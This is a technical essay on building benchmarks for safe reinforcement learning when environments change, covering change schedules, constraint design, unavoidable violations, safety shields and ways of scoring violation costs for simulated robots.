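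Averages can also hide opposite effects. In another task, a car has to build up momentum to escape a valley. Giving it 50% more power raised A2C's score from −9 to 95 but lowered PPO's from −61 to −100.

A change that lowers the old policies' scores may have made the task impossible rather than given a controller something to learn. To tell which, the builder should also train a reference controller from scratch in the new condition. If it does well where the old policies do badly, adaptation can help. The builder should separately check whether any controller can still meet the safety limit.

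NS-Gym's other measure doesn't need any controllers. It is the largest difference in transition probability between the two environments:

$$\max_{s,\,a,\,s'} \big|P_0(s' \mid s,a) - P_1(s' \mid s,a)\big|.$$

This measure describes the size of a change but not its effect. In FrozenLake, a grid world where the controller crosses slippery ice, the controller at first moves in its intended direction with probability 0.7. The measure is 0.1 whether this probability falls to 0.6, which makes the ice more slippery, or rises to 0.8, which makes it less slippery. One learned controller that was not notified of the change reached the goal in 66% of episodes at 0.6 and 91% at 0.8.

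The measure can even be large when the task is unaffected. Suppose that in a corner of the grid, far from any sensible route, a move that always worked now always fails. The measure takes its maximum value of 1, but a good controller's score stays the same because it never goes there.

The measure is useless for MuJoCo robots because their physics is essentially deterministic. A given action in a given state leads to one next state with probability 1, so even a tiny increase in mass changes the next state slightly and raises the measure to 1.

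A small value can also mislead. If a robot that never used to fall now has a 1% chance of falling at every step, the measure may be only 0.01, yet the robot has almost no chance of staying up for 1,000 steps. Running controllers gives much better evidence of difficulty.

### Abrupt or gradual

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, describes what different patterns of change require of a learner. After an abrupt change, the learner has to detect the change quickly and stop relying on older evidence. During gradual drift, it has to track a moving target without overreacting to noise. When conditions recur, it has to store what it learned and retrieve it at the right time.

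Safety is easier to score after an abrupt change than during gradual drift, because the builder can count violations from a definite change point. A robot with a slowly wearing joint might exceed its speed limit a little more often each day, without any single day standing out. One solution is to train reference controllers at several stages of the drift and compare the adapting controller with the one from the nearest stage.

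A benchmark can also test abrupt and gradual changes in the same environment. *DARLING* (2026) uses a task with two long branches, each with a reward at the end. In the abrupt version, the two rewards swap places at random times. In the gradual version, they change steadily over the run. The comparison is imperfect because choosing the wrong branch loses little reward when the two drifting rewards are nearly equal, so a controller may get through most of a gradual change without having to make a difficult choice.

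Tests of sudden and gradual change should also have a similar total amount of change. Otherwise, a controller may seem to handle gradual change better only because the change was smaller. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a *variation budget*, which limits how far the environment can move. Its generator picks a random target environment, uses the budget to move towards it, and picks a new target on arrival. A benchmark builder could use the same budget in one jump or spread it over a million steps.

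### During an episode or between episodes

A change between episodes tests whether a controller can work under new conditions from a standard starting position. A change during an episode also tests whether it can recover from wherever it is at the time. Two robot benchmarks from 2026 are designed to measure the effect of changes during an episode.

Both benchmarks test pretrained controllers that move a robot arm according to camera images and written instructions. The controllers don't learn during the test, and the main score is whether they complete the task, so neither benchmark measures safety violations or adaptation through learning. Their experimental design is still useful for a benchmark that does.

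*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has 8,000 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair have the same task, starting state and random seed, and the second repeats the first's actions exactly until the gripper comes close to the relevant object. Then something changes in the second run only, such as the target moving, the camera shifting or an obstacle appearing. Each of the eight kinds of change has 1,000 pairs, and the change stays in place until the run ends.

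All 14 controllers did worse after a change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Moving the target caused the largest drop for 11 of them. SmolVLA had the smallest overall drop, but it succeeded only 26.1% of the time without a change, so its success rate had little room to fall. After a change, it failed in 56.1% of the cases it had previously solved, the highest proportion of any controller. A benchmark builder should report this proportion as well as the raw drop, or weak controllers will look robust.

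These controllers may have reacted badly because they often carry out several queued actions before observing the scene again. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of queued actions for four controllers, and the loss was at least 11.1 points at every setting.

Comparing the pairs doesn't show whether a controller fails because the changed scene is harder in itself or because the change interrupted it. Zhang and colleagues also tested moving the camera either before a run started or partway through. X-VLA, one of the controllers, succeeded in 68.2% of runs with the original camera position, 1.3% with the camera moved from the start, and 12.4% with it moved partway through. The interrupted runs did better than those with the camera moved from the start, probably because the robot had already made progress with a view it could use.

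Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, applied this idea to many kinds of change. CALVIN tasks consist of five instructions in a row, and each case changes something during one instruction. There are three runs, identical up to the start of that instruction. In *Base* nothing changes. In *Pre* the change is in place when the instruction begins, and in *Mid* it arrives while the robot is moving. The total loss then splits exactly into two parts:

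$$\text{Mid} - \text{Base} = (\text{Pre} - \text{Base}) + (\text{Mid} - \text{Pre}).$$

The first part is the loss from working in the changed world, and the second is the effect of timing. Across ten controllers and eight main kinds of change, controllers lost 9.3 points from working in the changed world and regained 2.4 from the timing, for a total loss of 6.9.

The timing effect depended on the kind of change. Changes to what the robot sees, such as camera noise or different lighting, did 5.4 points less damage when they arrived mid-motion. Physical changes, such as a moved target or a push on the arm, showed no detectable timing effect (−0.6 points, 95% interval −2.2 to +0.9). Pakdamansavoji fixed the hypotheses before running these cases, but in an internal record rather than a public registry.

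Timing may still matter for other physical changes. The robot was tested only with a single push and a block slipping from the gripper, and neither altered its body. A running robot that loses a leg could fall immediately, and a success score for arm tasks provides little evidence about that.

The changes also lowered success on the next instruction. Among cases where all three runs completed the affected instruction, the next one succeeded in 85.5% of Base runs, 78.0% of Pre runs and 77.5% of Mid runs. Scoring only the episode or instruction in which a change happens can therefore miss part of the harm it does.

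The same design would work for a controller that keeps learning. Before an episode, the builder would save the controller's weights, optimiser state, stored experience and random seeds, and run three copies from that saved state. One copy would run without the change, one with the change from the start of the episode, and one with the change introduced midway.

Copies of a run have to match until their conditions differ. Pakdamansavoji found that restoring a saved simulator state could shift positions by up to a centimetre, so each run replays its actions from the beginning. As a check, 293 runs repeated the procedure without changing anything, and 283 of them matched the original bit for bit.

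If a change is triggered by the robot's behaviour, it may never occur in some trials. In CALVIN-MAX, the change took effect in only 45% to 81% of the main cases, depending on the controller. In the others, the controller had often already failed an earlier instruction. Those cases kept their original result, which pulled the average loss towards zero. In a safety benchmark, a robot that lies still would never face a change triggered by running at 2 metres per second. The benchmark should report how often each controller faced the change, or else apply the change at a fixed time.

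### How long each phase lasts

Each phase has to be long enough for the controller to learn something it could later forget. If a controller barely improves the first time it faces a condition, it may score about the same when that condition returns, which looks like perfect retention.

A good way to choose how long each phase lasts is to train a reference controller from scratch in each condition and see when it stops improving. Phases much shorter than that test how quickly a controller adapts, while much longer ones leave more time for old skills to fade and for plasticity to decline.

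*Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Caccia, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) proposes a harder alternative to the ten-job Continual World sequence, with 20 Meta-World jobs and 500,000 steps per job instead of a million. This is a reasonable stress test, but it changes the jobs, their number and the phase length together. A builder can isolate the effect of phase length by repeating the same sequence with only the length changed.

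If every phase has the same length, a controller could learn to anticipate the changes. *DARLING* avoids this by drawing abrupt change points from a geometric distribution, which makes a change equally likely at every opportunity, however long the current phase has lasted. However, phase lengths then vary widely. If the average is a million steps, about one phase in ten will be shorter than 100,000. The builder should draw several schedules in advance and run every controller on all of them, so that none benefits from a lucky draw.

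### Whether conditions return, and in what order

Separate tests of old conditions, like those in COOM, can detect that a skill has faded even if its condition never returns. But if learning is off during these tests, they don't show how long the controller takes to recover the skill or how often it breaks the safety limit in the meantime. Those may be the most important facts about forgetting for a deployed robot.

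Some continual learning research does not include re-entry. Caccia and colleagues assume in their formal setting that conditions never come back, and they measure retention by testing the controller on all the tasks.

The length of the gap before a condition returns also matters. If A, B, C and D are conditions, the sequence A–B–A tests retention after one intervening phase, and A–B–C–D–A tests it after three. The two gaps are best compared in separate runs, because in a single run the controller would have had extra practice with A before the second gap.

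A regular cycle such as A–B–A–B suits studies of seasons, where a controller can benefit from anticipating the next change. An irregular sequence is usually more realistic for faults.

Order can also distort results. Learning one condition can make the next one easier or harder, and a network that has trained for longer may be less able to learn. If a slippery floor always comes fourth, a poor score could be due to the floor, the condition before it, or how long the network has trained. Caccia and colleagues used only one order for their 20 jobs, though it was alphabetical, which at least avoids choosing an order that suits a particular method.

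The best solution is to use several balanced sequences. With four conditions, four sequences are enough to put each condition once in each position and to have it follow each of the others once. A fifth phase can then bring back the first condition. Here is an example for the half-cheetah:

| Sequence | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Re-entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal | Heavy torso | Strong gravity | Slippery floor | Normal |
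| B | Heavy torso | Slippery floor | Normal | Strong gravity | Heavy torso |
| C | Slippery floor | Strong gravity | Heavy torso | Normal | Slippery floor |
| D | Strong gravity | Normal | Slippery floor | Heavy torso | Strong gravity |

Each controller should run all four sequences with several random seeds. The builder should report results for each sequence as well as the combined results, because a controller might fail only when a slippery floor follows a heavy torso. If four sequences take too long, the builder can run just one order forwards and backwards, which will still catch some problems. If the machine must start in its normal state, as most real machines do, the builder can keep the first phase the same and vary the order of the rest.

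### How much variety each phase contains

So far, each phase has had one fixed setting. A builder can instead draw a new setting for every episode, such as a floor friction between 0.8 and 1.2, and change the range of possible settings at each change point. This prevents a controller from memorising a single setting, but too much variety can cause another problem.

Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, studied this in Banyan, a grid world where the controller collects and combines objects to make a goal object. The controller trained on ten collections of tasks, one after another. Seth and colleagues varied the number of map layouts and the number of recipe structures in each collection. They measured the *transfer gap* at each change,

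$$\Delta_i = S_{\text{start}}(d_i) - S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1}),$$

where S is the success rate and d_i is the i-th collection. A negative gap means that success drops at the change.

As variety increased, the gap got closer to zero, so the changes became less disruptive. But the most varied training didn't produce the best learner. With 16 layouts and 16 structures, success at the end of each collection rose from about 0.69 on the first collection to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, it was 0.79 on the third and only 0.81 on the tenth.

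Old skills showed the opposite pattern. At the highest variety, success on the first collection rose from about 0.77 to 0.93 by the end of the run, even though the controller never trained on it again. Seth and colleagues think the network kept improving at what all the collections had in common, at the expense of what was specific to each new one.

The plateau remained with larger networks, a different memory architecture and three continual learning methods, including replay. It also appeared in Kinetix, a simulated physics domain. However, most of these experiments used only three random seeds, and none included a safety cost.

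The amount of variety within each phase changes what a benchmark tests. If each phase is extremely varied, a controller may handle the changes with one general policy and score well on retention while learning little new. A benchmark builder should test at least two levels of variety and check whether the ranking of controllers stays the same.

### What the controller knows about a change

The last choice is how much information the controller gets about a change. NS-Gym's basic notification level gives the controller a flag when a parameter changes, and the detailed level adds the size of the change. The toolkit can also provide a model of the environment for planning, which is up to date under detailed notification but doesn't include future changes. Without detailed notification, the controller has to plan with a model of the original environment.

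When a probability changes, such as the chance of slipping on ice, NS-Gym reports the distance between the old and new distributions. This distance has no sign, so on its own it doesn't show whether the ice became more or less slippery. Observations also include the number of steps since the episode began. If changes always come at the same step, a learning controller could use this count to anticipate them even with notification off, so a strict test should remove the count from the observations.

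Results from different papers are hard to compare because the papers make very different assumptions. Keplinger and colleagues list 11 earlier formulations of changing environments. Six assume that the controller knows when a change has happened, and only two of those also give it the new parameter values.

It seems obvious that more information should help, and Keplinger and colleagues conclude that detailed notification generally improves performance. Their CartPole results under continuous change are less clear. In this experiment only the pole's mass changed, rising by 0.1 at every step. The scores are average numbers of steps before the pole fell or the episode reached its limit of 2,500 steps:

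| Controller | With notification | Without notification |
|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 702.7 | 149.0 |
| PA-MCTS, 25% old policy | 1,392.2 | 109.4 |
| PA-MCTS, 50% old policy | 96.2 | 55.2 |
| PA-MCTS, 75% old policy | 100.0 | 95.6 |
| DDQN | 100.8 | 96.0 |
| AlphaZero | 203.7 | 251.5 |

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) chooses actions by simulating many possible futures in a model. Notification updates that model to the current pole mass; otherwise, the model still has the original light pole. Unsurprisingly, MCTS benefits a lot from notification. PA-MCTS combines this search with an old learned policy, and notification helped it most when it relied mainly on search. DDQN, a purely learned controller that gets a little extra training when it receives notification, hardly improved.

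AlphaZero, which combines search with a trained neural network, did worse with notification. The difference of 48 steps is about eight times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be noise. The network had trained only on the original pole, so it may have guided the search poorly when the pole was much heavier. Keplinger and colleagues don't explain the result and describe AlphaZero as doing exceptionally well with notification.

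Notification also had opposite effects on AlphaZero in the experiments with a single change. When the pole's mass jumped from 0.1 to 1.0, notification reduced AlphaZero's score from 441 to 231. When the mass jumped to 1.5, notification raised the score from 273 to 902.

Across the four environments with continuous change, notification raised the average score in 14 of 27 comparisons, lowered it in 10 and made no difference in 3, counting each PA-MCTS setting separately. Many of the differences are small compared with their errors. On FrozenLake, only one of seven controllers improved. The results support the claim that an up-to-date model can help a great deal when the controller plans mostly by search, but not the broader claim that notification generally helps under continuous change.

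Caccia and colleagues trained a controller that had a memory of recent events and replayed old experience, but they never told it which task it was doing. It outperformed the comparison controllers that received a task label. The performance of labelled controllers is therefore not always an upper limit, because a controller without labels may be able to work out the condition from what happens when it acts.

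A benchmark should run each controller with and without notification of changes and report both results. Imperfect notification is also worth testing for safety, because a real fault detector can be late, miss a fault or raise a false alarm. A robot that slows down only after a warning may be safe in a simulator where the warning always arrives on time, but unsafe when the warning is late or missing.

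## Choosing a safety constraint that tests something

A change to a robot can also change how much its safety constraint matters. A speed limit that holds back a healthy robot may be irrelevant to one that can only crawl, and the crawling robot will then score as perfectly safe. The benchmark's builder therefore has to check the constraint in every condition on the schedule, but must first choose how strict to make it and what shape the cost should have.

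### Soft and hard constraints

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a paper about a legged robot for work on the Moon, distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones. A hard constraint rules out events that are never acceptable, such as a collision with a sensitive part of the robot. A soft constraint allows temporary violations if necessary, such as briefly exceeding a speed limit.

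Soft constraints can permit a lot of unsafe behavior. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses velocity tasks with a cost of 1 for each step over the speed limit and a cost limit of 25 per episode. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the robot may speed for 2.5% of every episode. If the limit applies to the average over episodes, a robot that speeds throughout one episode in 40 and never in the others also complies. An averaged limit would be a poor constraint for a machine that one episode of constant speeding could wreck.

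Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, write the hard version as a condition on every time step,

$$s_t \in \mathcal{S}_c \quad \text{for all } t,$$

where $\mathcal{S}_c$ is the set of safe states. One violation shows that a controller fails this test, but no number of clean episodes shows that it passes. After 300 independent episodes without a violation, the true failure rate could still be about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Episodes aren't independent while a controller is learning, so even that figure is only a rough guide.

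*SB-TRPO* sets the cost limit to zero, which makes the constraint hard. Costs are never negative, so a single violation would raise the average above zero.

However, a pass-or-fail test of a hard constraint may not distinguish the controllers. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a paper on robots that learn to walk, notes that no technique yet guarantees near-zero violations during learning. If every controller fails at least once, the benchmark has to count failures to distinguish them. Coursey and colleagues chose soft constraints to study the trade-off between safety and adaptation, and left hard constraints as an open problem. Soft constraints are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but the results can't support a claim that any of them is ready for a machine that must never fail.

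### The shape of the cost

The simplest cost is a flag that equals 1 on every step that breaks the rule. It measures how long a violation lasts but not how severe it is. The half-cheetah's speed limit, for example, is 3.2096 metres per second. A robot that runs at 3.3 m/s for 100 steps has a total cost of 100, while one that runs at 6 m/s for 10 steps has a total of 10. If the cost is instead the excess speed at each step, the totals are 9.0 and 27.9, so the faster robot has the higher cost.

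*V-OCBF* (2025), a paper on learning safety filters, turns the speed rule into a graded measure by subtracting the current speed from the limit. The result is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. This suits a filter, which has to account for how close the robot is to the limit. But a benchmark shouldn't add up these values over an episode, because slow steps would cancel fast ones. It should instead add up the excess over the limit at each step, counting zero when there is none.

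Builders should also check which cost their software computes. Ji and colleagues describe the velocity cost in their paper as the magnitude of the robot's velocity, but the suite's documentation page, Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, defines it as a flag.

Another option is to end the episode at the first violation. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) does this for a bicycle robot that drives, balances and jumps. Training episodes end if a wheel lands too fast, the motors draw too much power, or the body hits the ground, among other limits. On the real robot, such a violation would be an immediate failure and could damage the hardware. If episodes continued after a violation, the controller might learn to recover from accidents that the real robot wouldn't survive.

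When a crash ends an episode, the simulator resets the robot, so the robot loses only the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode. For a badly injured robot, that reward may be negative, because the robot is penalized for effort and makes little progress. The controller could then raise its return by crashing early, so the benchmark should also record the crash as a cost. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) counts a fall once, at the final step, and then ends the episode, so every fall counts the same whenever it happens.

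A cost that continues after an accident doesn't have this property. Suppose a robot can knock over a lamp, and the cost is 1 for every step the lamp is on the floor. If the lamp falls at step t of a T-step episode, the total cost is T − t. In a 1,000-step episode, the total is 900 if the lamp falls at step 100 and 100 if it falls at step 900.

This can reverse a comparison. A controller that knocks the lamp over at step 100 in one episode out of five averages a cost of 180. One that knocks it over at step 900 in every episode averages 100, so it seems safer despite having five times as many accidents. Changes make the problem worse, because an injured robot moves more slowly and tends to have its accidents later. The coffee-mug cost in the robot arm benchmark of Coursey and colleagues has this form.

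A continuing penalty makes sense if the harm builds up, as with a chemical leak, and it also rewards a controller for repairing the damage. Otherwise, it is better to penalize the accident once and record when it happened.

### Three tests for every condition

The constraint should *bind*, meaning a controller trained only to maximise reward should break it. The builder can check this by training such a controller in each condition.

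Some robots satisfy a constraint without any help from the controller. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* describes a physical six-legged robot that learned to walk within 20 minutes without falling, because its extra legs kept it stable. A rule against falling would test very little on that robot, though it might become a useful test if the robot lost two legs.

Safety-Gymnasium sets each robot's speed limit at 50% of the maximum speed that the robot reached after a million steps of training with PPO. The half-cheetah's limit of 3.2096 m/s therefore implies a top speed of about 6.4 m/s. The limits have changed between versions of the suite. The half-cheetah's rose by 11%, the hopper's nearly doubled, and the humanoid's fell by 40%, so a paper should state which version it used. All of these limits are based on the speeds of intact robots.

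The 2025 experiment by Coursey and colleagues offers evidence on whether the half-cheetah's speed limit still binds after an injury. The returns of PPO+EWC, the continual learning algorithm that ignored the limit, give a rough estimate of how fast the robot ran. The reward at each step is forward speed minus an effort penalty of at most 0.6. Assuming the usual 1,000-step episodes, the average speed is between the return divided by 1,000 and that figure plus 0.6.

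| Condition | Final return | Implied average speed | Total cost per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both legs | 4,690 | 4.7 to 5.3 m/s | 25,044 |
| Back leg missing | 1,707 | 1.7 to 2.3 m/s | 1,074 |
| Front leg missing | 1,386 | 1.4 to 2.0 m/s | 707 |

The robot ran well above the speed limit with both legs but averaged well below it with either leg missing, and its cost fell by a factor of 23 or 35, depending on the leg. The limit still has some effect, because the injured robot sometimes exceeded it. But most of the apparent improvement in safety came from the robot being less able to run, and Coursey and colleagues link the low costs to poorer performance. Practice may also explain part of the gap, since the controller visited the intact condition four times and each injury only twice.

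The ant's results were more mixed. The same controller's cost was 11,543 on the intact robot, 2,551 without the back legs and 6,847 without the front legs. The speed limit therefore still restrains an ant without front legs, so the builder has to check the limit in each condition, not just once for each robot.

If the constraint doesn't bind after an injury, the builder can repeat Safety-Gymnasium's procedure on the injured robot and set the limit at half its new top speed. Alternatively, the builder can choose a constraint that is likely to become harder to satisfy after an injury. For example, the lunar robot has limits on the peak force of its footsteps and on sideways slipping of its weight-bearing feet. Both limits would probably be harder to meet if the robot had to carry the same body on fewer legs.

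A controller should also be able to satisfy the constraint and still earn a useful return. On the half-cheetah, the reward at each step is never more than the forward speed, so a robot that always obeys the speed limit can earn at most about 3,210 in 1,000 steps. This is roughly two-thirds of what PPO+EWC earned by ignoring the limit, so a safe controller can still perform well. The figure can also be used to check published results, since any higher return means the robot exceeded the limit at some point.

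It is harder to show that a constraint is impossible to satisfy. If every trained controller fails, the constraint may be impossible or the learning algorithms may be too weak. A scripted solution, such as a hand-planned path that takes a robot arm around an obstacle, can show that the constraint is satisfiable from at least one starting state.

Finally, a controller must not be able to get the best score by doing nothing. A motionless robot never breaks a speed limit, and an arm that never reaches for anything rarely knocks anything over. In the 2026 arm experiments, the algorithm with the lowest cost had a success rate of 0.01.

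Some reward functions even give points for inactivity. The ant gets 1 point for every step in which it hasn't fallen over or jumped too high. If it stands still for a whole 1,000-step episode, it gets about 1,000 points without violating the safety constraint, compared with about 2,700 for the controllers that limited their speed. A builder should run a motionless controller in every condition and subtract its return from those of the other controllers, so that standing still scores zero.

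The scoring rules can also exclude inactive controllers. In the main comparison in *SB-TRPO*, an algorithm can have the best safety result only if its reward is positive, and the best reward only if its probability of being safe is at least 50%. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) uses a stricter rule for a simulated six-legged robot. The score is zero if the robot is stable for less than 95% of the time. Otherwise, it is a geometric mean of several measures, including speed, so a robot that stays still gets almost nothing. But a robot that is stable 94% of the time scores the same as one that falls immediately, so a benchmark with such a cut-off should publish the separate measures too.

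A builder can also choose a task in which safety and reward both require action. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) modifies the pole-balancing task so that the cart must move from its resting position to a goal at the edge of the permitted track. The pole falls if the controller stops acting, and balancing the pole is not enough to bring the cart to the goal.

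### When no controller could have complied

A condition can pass all three tests and still produce violations that no controller could have prevented. Take a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 40 m ahead. A vehicle with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. With good brakes that provide 8 m/s², this is 25 m, so the vehicle is safe. If the brakes suddenly lose half their power, the vehicle needs 50 m and will hit the obstacle whatever the controller does. Only a vehicle already at or below 17.9 m/s could have stopped in time.

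Eisele and colleagues call a state *viable* if some policy can keep the system safe from there, with high probability, over a given period. At 40 m from the obstacle, speeds up to 25.3 m/s were viable with good brakes, but after the fault the limit was 17.9 m/s. The fault therefore made the vehicle's state unviable without changing its speed or position.

The crash therefore measures how cautious the controller was before the change and gives no evidence that it adapted badly afterwards. To separate the two, the benchmark needs an informed controller, which starts from the same state and knows the new dynamics immediately. This table compares it with a controller that takes half a second to start braking:

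| Speed at the change | Informed controller | Controller that brakes half a second late |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | Hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s | Hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s |
| 17 m/s | Stops after 36 m | Hits the obstacle at 6.1 m/s |

At 20 m/s, the crash was unavoidable and the delay added 3.7 m/s to the impact speed, while at 17 m/s the crash happened only because of the delay. A benchmark should therefore report both the controller's violation and the informed controller's. It also needs to grade violations by severity, because a yes-or-no flag would give both controllers the same score at 20 m/s and hide the effect of the delay.

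A benchmark shouldn't simply discard unavoidable violations, since caution before a change can be valuable. A controller that has experienced brake failure before might reasonably drive at 17.9 m/s near obstacles, about a tenth slower than it otherwise would. The benchmark can measure this caution by reporting how often each controller was in a viable state when the change occurred. But it isn't fair to expect this caution from a controller that has never encountered a brake failure and has no information that one is possible.

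This issue is most serious when changes happen during an episode. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, a six-legged robot loses a leg without any reset of its pose, velocity or ground contacts, so it may already be falling when the controller can first react. Changes between episodes are much less likely to cause this kind of violation.

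No simple formula gives the viable states of a walking robot. The builder can estimate them by training a reference controller for the new condition and starting it from states saved at the change point. The controller's training should include similar states, or it may fail only because it has never started mid-stride. The reference controller's violation is an upper estimate of the unavoidable violation, because a better controller might violate the constraint less.

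### Constraints that change

The safety rule may also have to change, and Tomashevskiy points out that designers often don't know the later constraints when they write the first ones. In the braking example, a rule of "at most 20 m/s when an obstacle is 40 m away" is safe with good brakes but permits a crash after the fault.

One solution is to define the constraint by the harm itself. A rule against collisions stays correct however well the brakes work, and the controller has to work out what speed the rule requires. But collisions are rare and severe, so a learner gets few warnings. A speed rule gives it a signal much earlier, but someone has to update the rule whenever the dynamics change.

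In a recent example of a changing constraint, the bicycle robot starts training with wide limits, which the developers progressively tighten as the controller improves. This makes sense as a training method, but it complicates measurement because a landing that was acceptable early in training may count as a violation later. A falling number of violations could therefore understate the improvement. A benchmark that uses this approach should also score the whole run against the final limits.

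To test whether a controller can follow a changing rule, a builder could keep the half-cheetah intact and lower its speed limit from 3.2 to 1.6 m/s for one phase, then restore the original limit.

The controller must also receive the new limit. The robot's sensors measure its speed but not the limit, so a controller that isn't told about a stricter limit can detect it only by violating it. Even when the controller is told, a robot running at 3 m/s takes time to slow down, and violations during that time are unavoidable. To avoid penalizing controllers for these violations, the benchmark can announce the new limit slightly in advance or subtract the violation that an informed controller would also incur.

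### What safety guarantees assume

Several recent methods offer some assurance of safety while a controller learns or adapts, but they rely on assumptions that a benchmark's changes can easily violate.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, deal with robots whose friction, mass or other physical properties vary without the controller being able to observe them. Their method works in four steps:

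1. Before deployment, a neural network learns a set of basis functions, which are building blocks for predicting the robot's next state.
2. During operation, the method finds the weighted combination of these functions that best fits recent movements. The weights serve as a description of the current dynamics.
3. The policy receives those weights along with the robot's state, so it can adjust its behaviour without retraining.
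4. A shield predicts the result of several possible actions, adds a safety margin based on past prediction errors, and filters out actions that fall within the margin.

The method assumes a known distribution of hidden parameters, and its basis functions must be able to represent any dynamics the robot encounters. Kwon and colleagues report good results on parameter values outside the training range, but a missing leg is a much bigger change than unusual friction, and the basis functions may not be able to represent it.

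The safety margin has a similar weakness. Its basic form uses conformal prediction. For example, with 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. This works if the next error comes from the same kind of situation as the earlier ones. Immediately after a change, the earlier errors come from the old dynamics, so the margin may be too small. An adaptive version adjusts the margin over time, but it first needs some data from the new condition.

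The guarantee applies to the average cost rate over an infinitely long run with the hidden parameter held fixed. Even 10,000 violations after a change would have no effect on that average if the robot then stayed safe forever. A benchmark of adaptation is mainly meant to measure those violations, so the guarantee can't replace that measurement.

Eisele and colleagues aim to minimise failures during training. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, learns a model of the robot and uses it to train a safety filter that replaces dangerous actions with the nearest acceptable ones. The filter also keeps the robot away from situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. As the robot collects more data, the model becomes reliable in more situations and the filter becomes less restrictive.

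On the pole-balancing task, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure in each of ten training runs. On that task and a simulated walker, it reduced failures by at least two orders of magnitude compared with the other methods. This measured reduction is impressive, but it doesn't guarantee zero failures.

Dyna-SAuR needs a definition of failure and an initial set of data from the robot. Its theory also assumes that the robot's response depends roughly linearly on the motor commands. The comparison counts failures only after the initial data collection. This is reasonable for a fixed robot, but after an injury the old data no longer match the robot, so a benchmark has to count failures while the controller collects new data.

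Eisele and colleagues don't test changing dynamics. Their algorithm estimates its uncertainty by comparing several models' predictions, and just after the robot was damaged, all of those models would have been trained on data from the intact robot. They might agree and all be wrong, in which case the filter would allow dangerous actions until new data exposed the error.

The method of Cao and colleagues, AutoSafe, relies on a safe fallback controller supplied in advance. It blends the learned action with the fallback action:

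$$\tilde{a} = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learned}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}.$$

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases, which also reduces random variation in the learned action. This avoids the abrupt corrections of an ordinary safety filter, which can disrupt learning.

But the fallback is only safe for the machine it was designed for. For example, a fallback designed for brakes that provide 8 m/s² could wait until a vehicle at 20 m/s is 25 m from an obstacle before braking fully. If the brakes provide only 4 m/s², the vehicle will hit the obstacle at 14 m/s, even though the fallback worked as designed.

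## Measuring safety violations around a change

A controller can stay within its cost limit on average and still far exceed it every time conditions change. Whether the score shows these violations depends on how the benchmark adds up the costs.

### An example run

Take an invented run with a cost limit of 10 per episode and three phases of 100 episodes each, in the order A, B, A. The controller starts each phase badly and then adapts:

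| Phase | Before adapting | After adapting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 20 episodes at cost 30 | 80 episodes at cost 5 | 1,000 |
| B | 10 episodes at cost 60 | 90 episodes at cost 4 | 960 |
| Second A | 5 episodes at cost 40 | 95 episodes at cost 5 | 675 |

Now compare this controller with a steady one that has a cost of 9 in every episode and so never exceeds the limit.

| Measure | Spiking controller | Steady controller |
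|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 2,635 | 2,700 |
| Mean cost per episode | 8.78 | 9.00 |
| Signed violation | −365 | −300 |
| Positive-part violation | 1,050 | 0 |
| Share of episodes above the limit | 11.7% (35 of 300) | 0% |
| Worst episode | 60 | 9 |
| Mean of the worst 10% of episodes | 41.7 | 9 |
| Mean cost in the 20 episodes after each change | 32.0 and 13.75 | 9 and 9 |
| Episodes until cost stays within the limit, after each change | 10 and 5 | 0 and 0 |

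The spiking controller looks safer on total cost, mean cost and signed violation. The steady controller looks safer on everything else.

### Totals and averages

Total cost is a good measure when every unit of cost does the same harm no matter when it occurs, as might be the case for wear on a gearbox. But total cost does not depend on the limit, and it grows with the length of the run.

The mean cost per episode makes runs of different lengths comparable, but it can mislead when episodes end early. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated one-legged hopper with a speed limit. Early in training, the algorithm TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, but its episodes were also much shorter, so it had less time to accumulate cost. A robot that has just lost a leg may also fall early, so a benchmark should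 report cost per step or episode length as well.

*Signed violation* subtracts the limit from each episode's cost and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}(C_m-d),$$

where C_m is the cost of episode m, d is the limit and M is the number of episodes. It is negative whenever the mean cost is below the limit, so it gives the same verdict as the mean. In the example, the cheap episodes more than pay for the expensive ones.

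Scoring each phase separately doesn't solve this. The spiking controller's mean costs are 10.0, 9.6 and 6.75, so it meets the limit in all three phases. The result also depends on how long the phases last. Phase B's mean cost would have been 15.2, well above the limit, if the phase had ended after 50 episodes, and 6.8 if it had lasted 200. The controller behaves the same way after the change in both cases, so a designer could turn a fail into a pass by making the phases longer.

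### Counting only the excess

*Positive-part violation* counts only episodes above the limit:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max(0,\;C_m-d).$$

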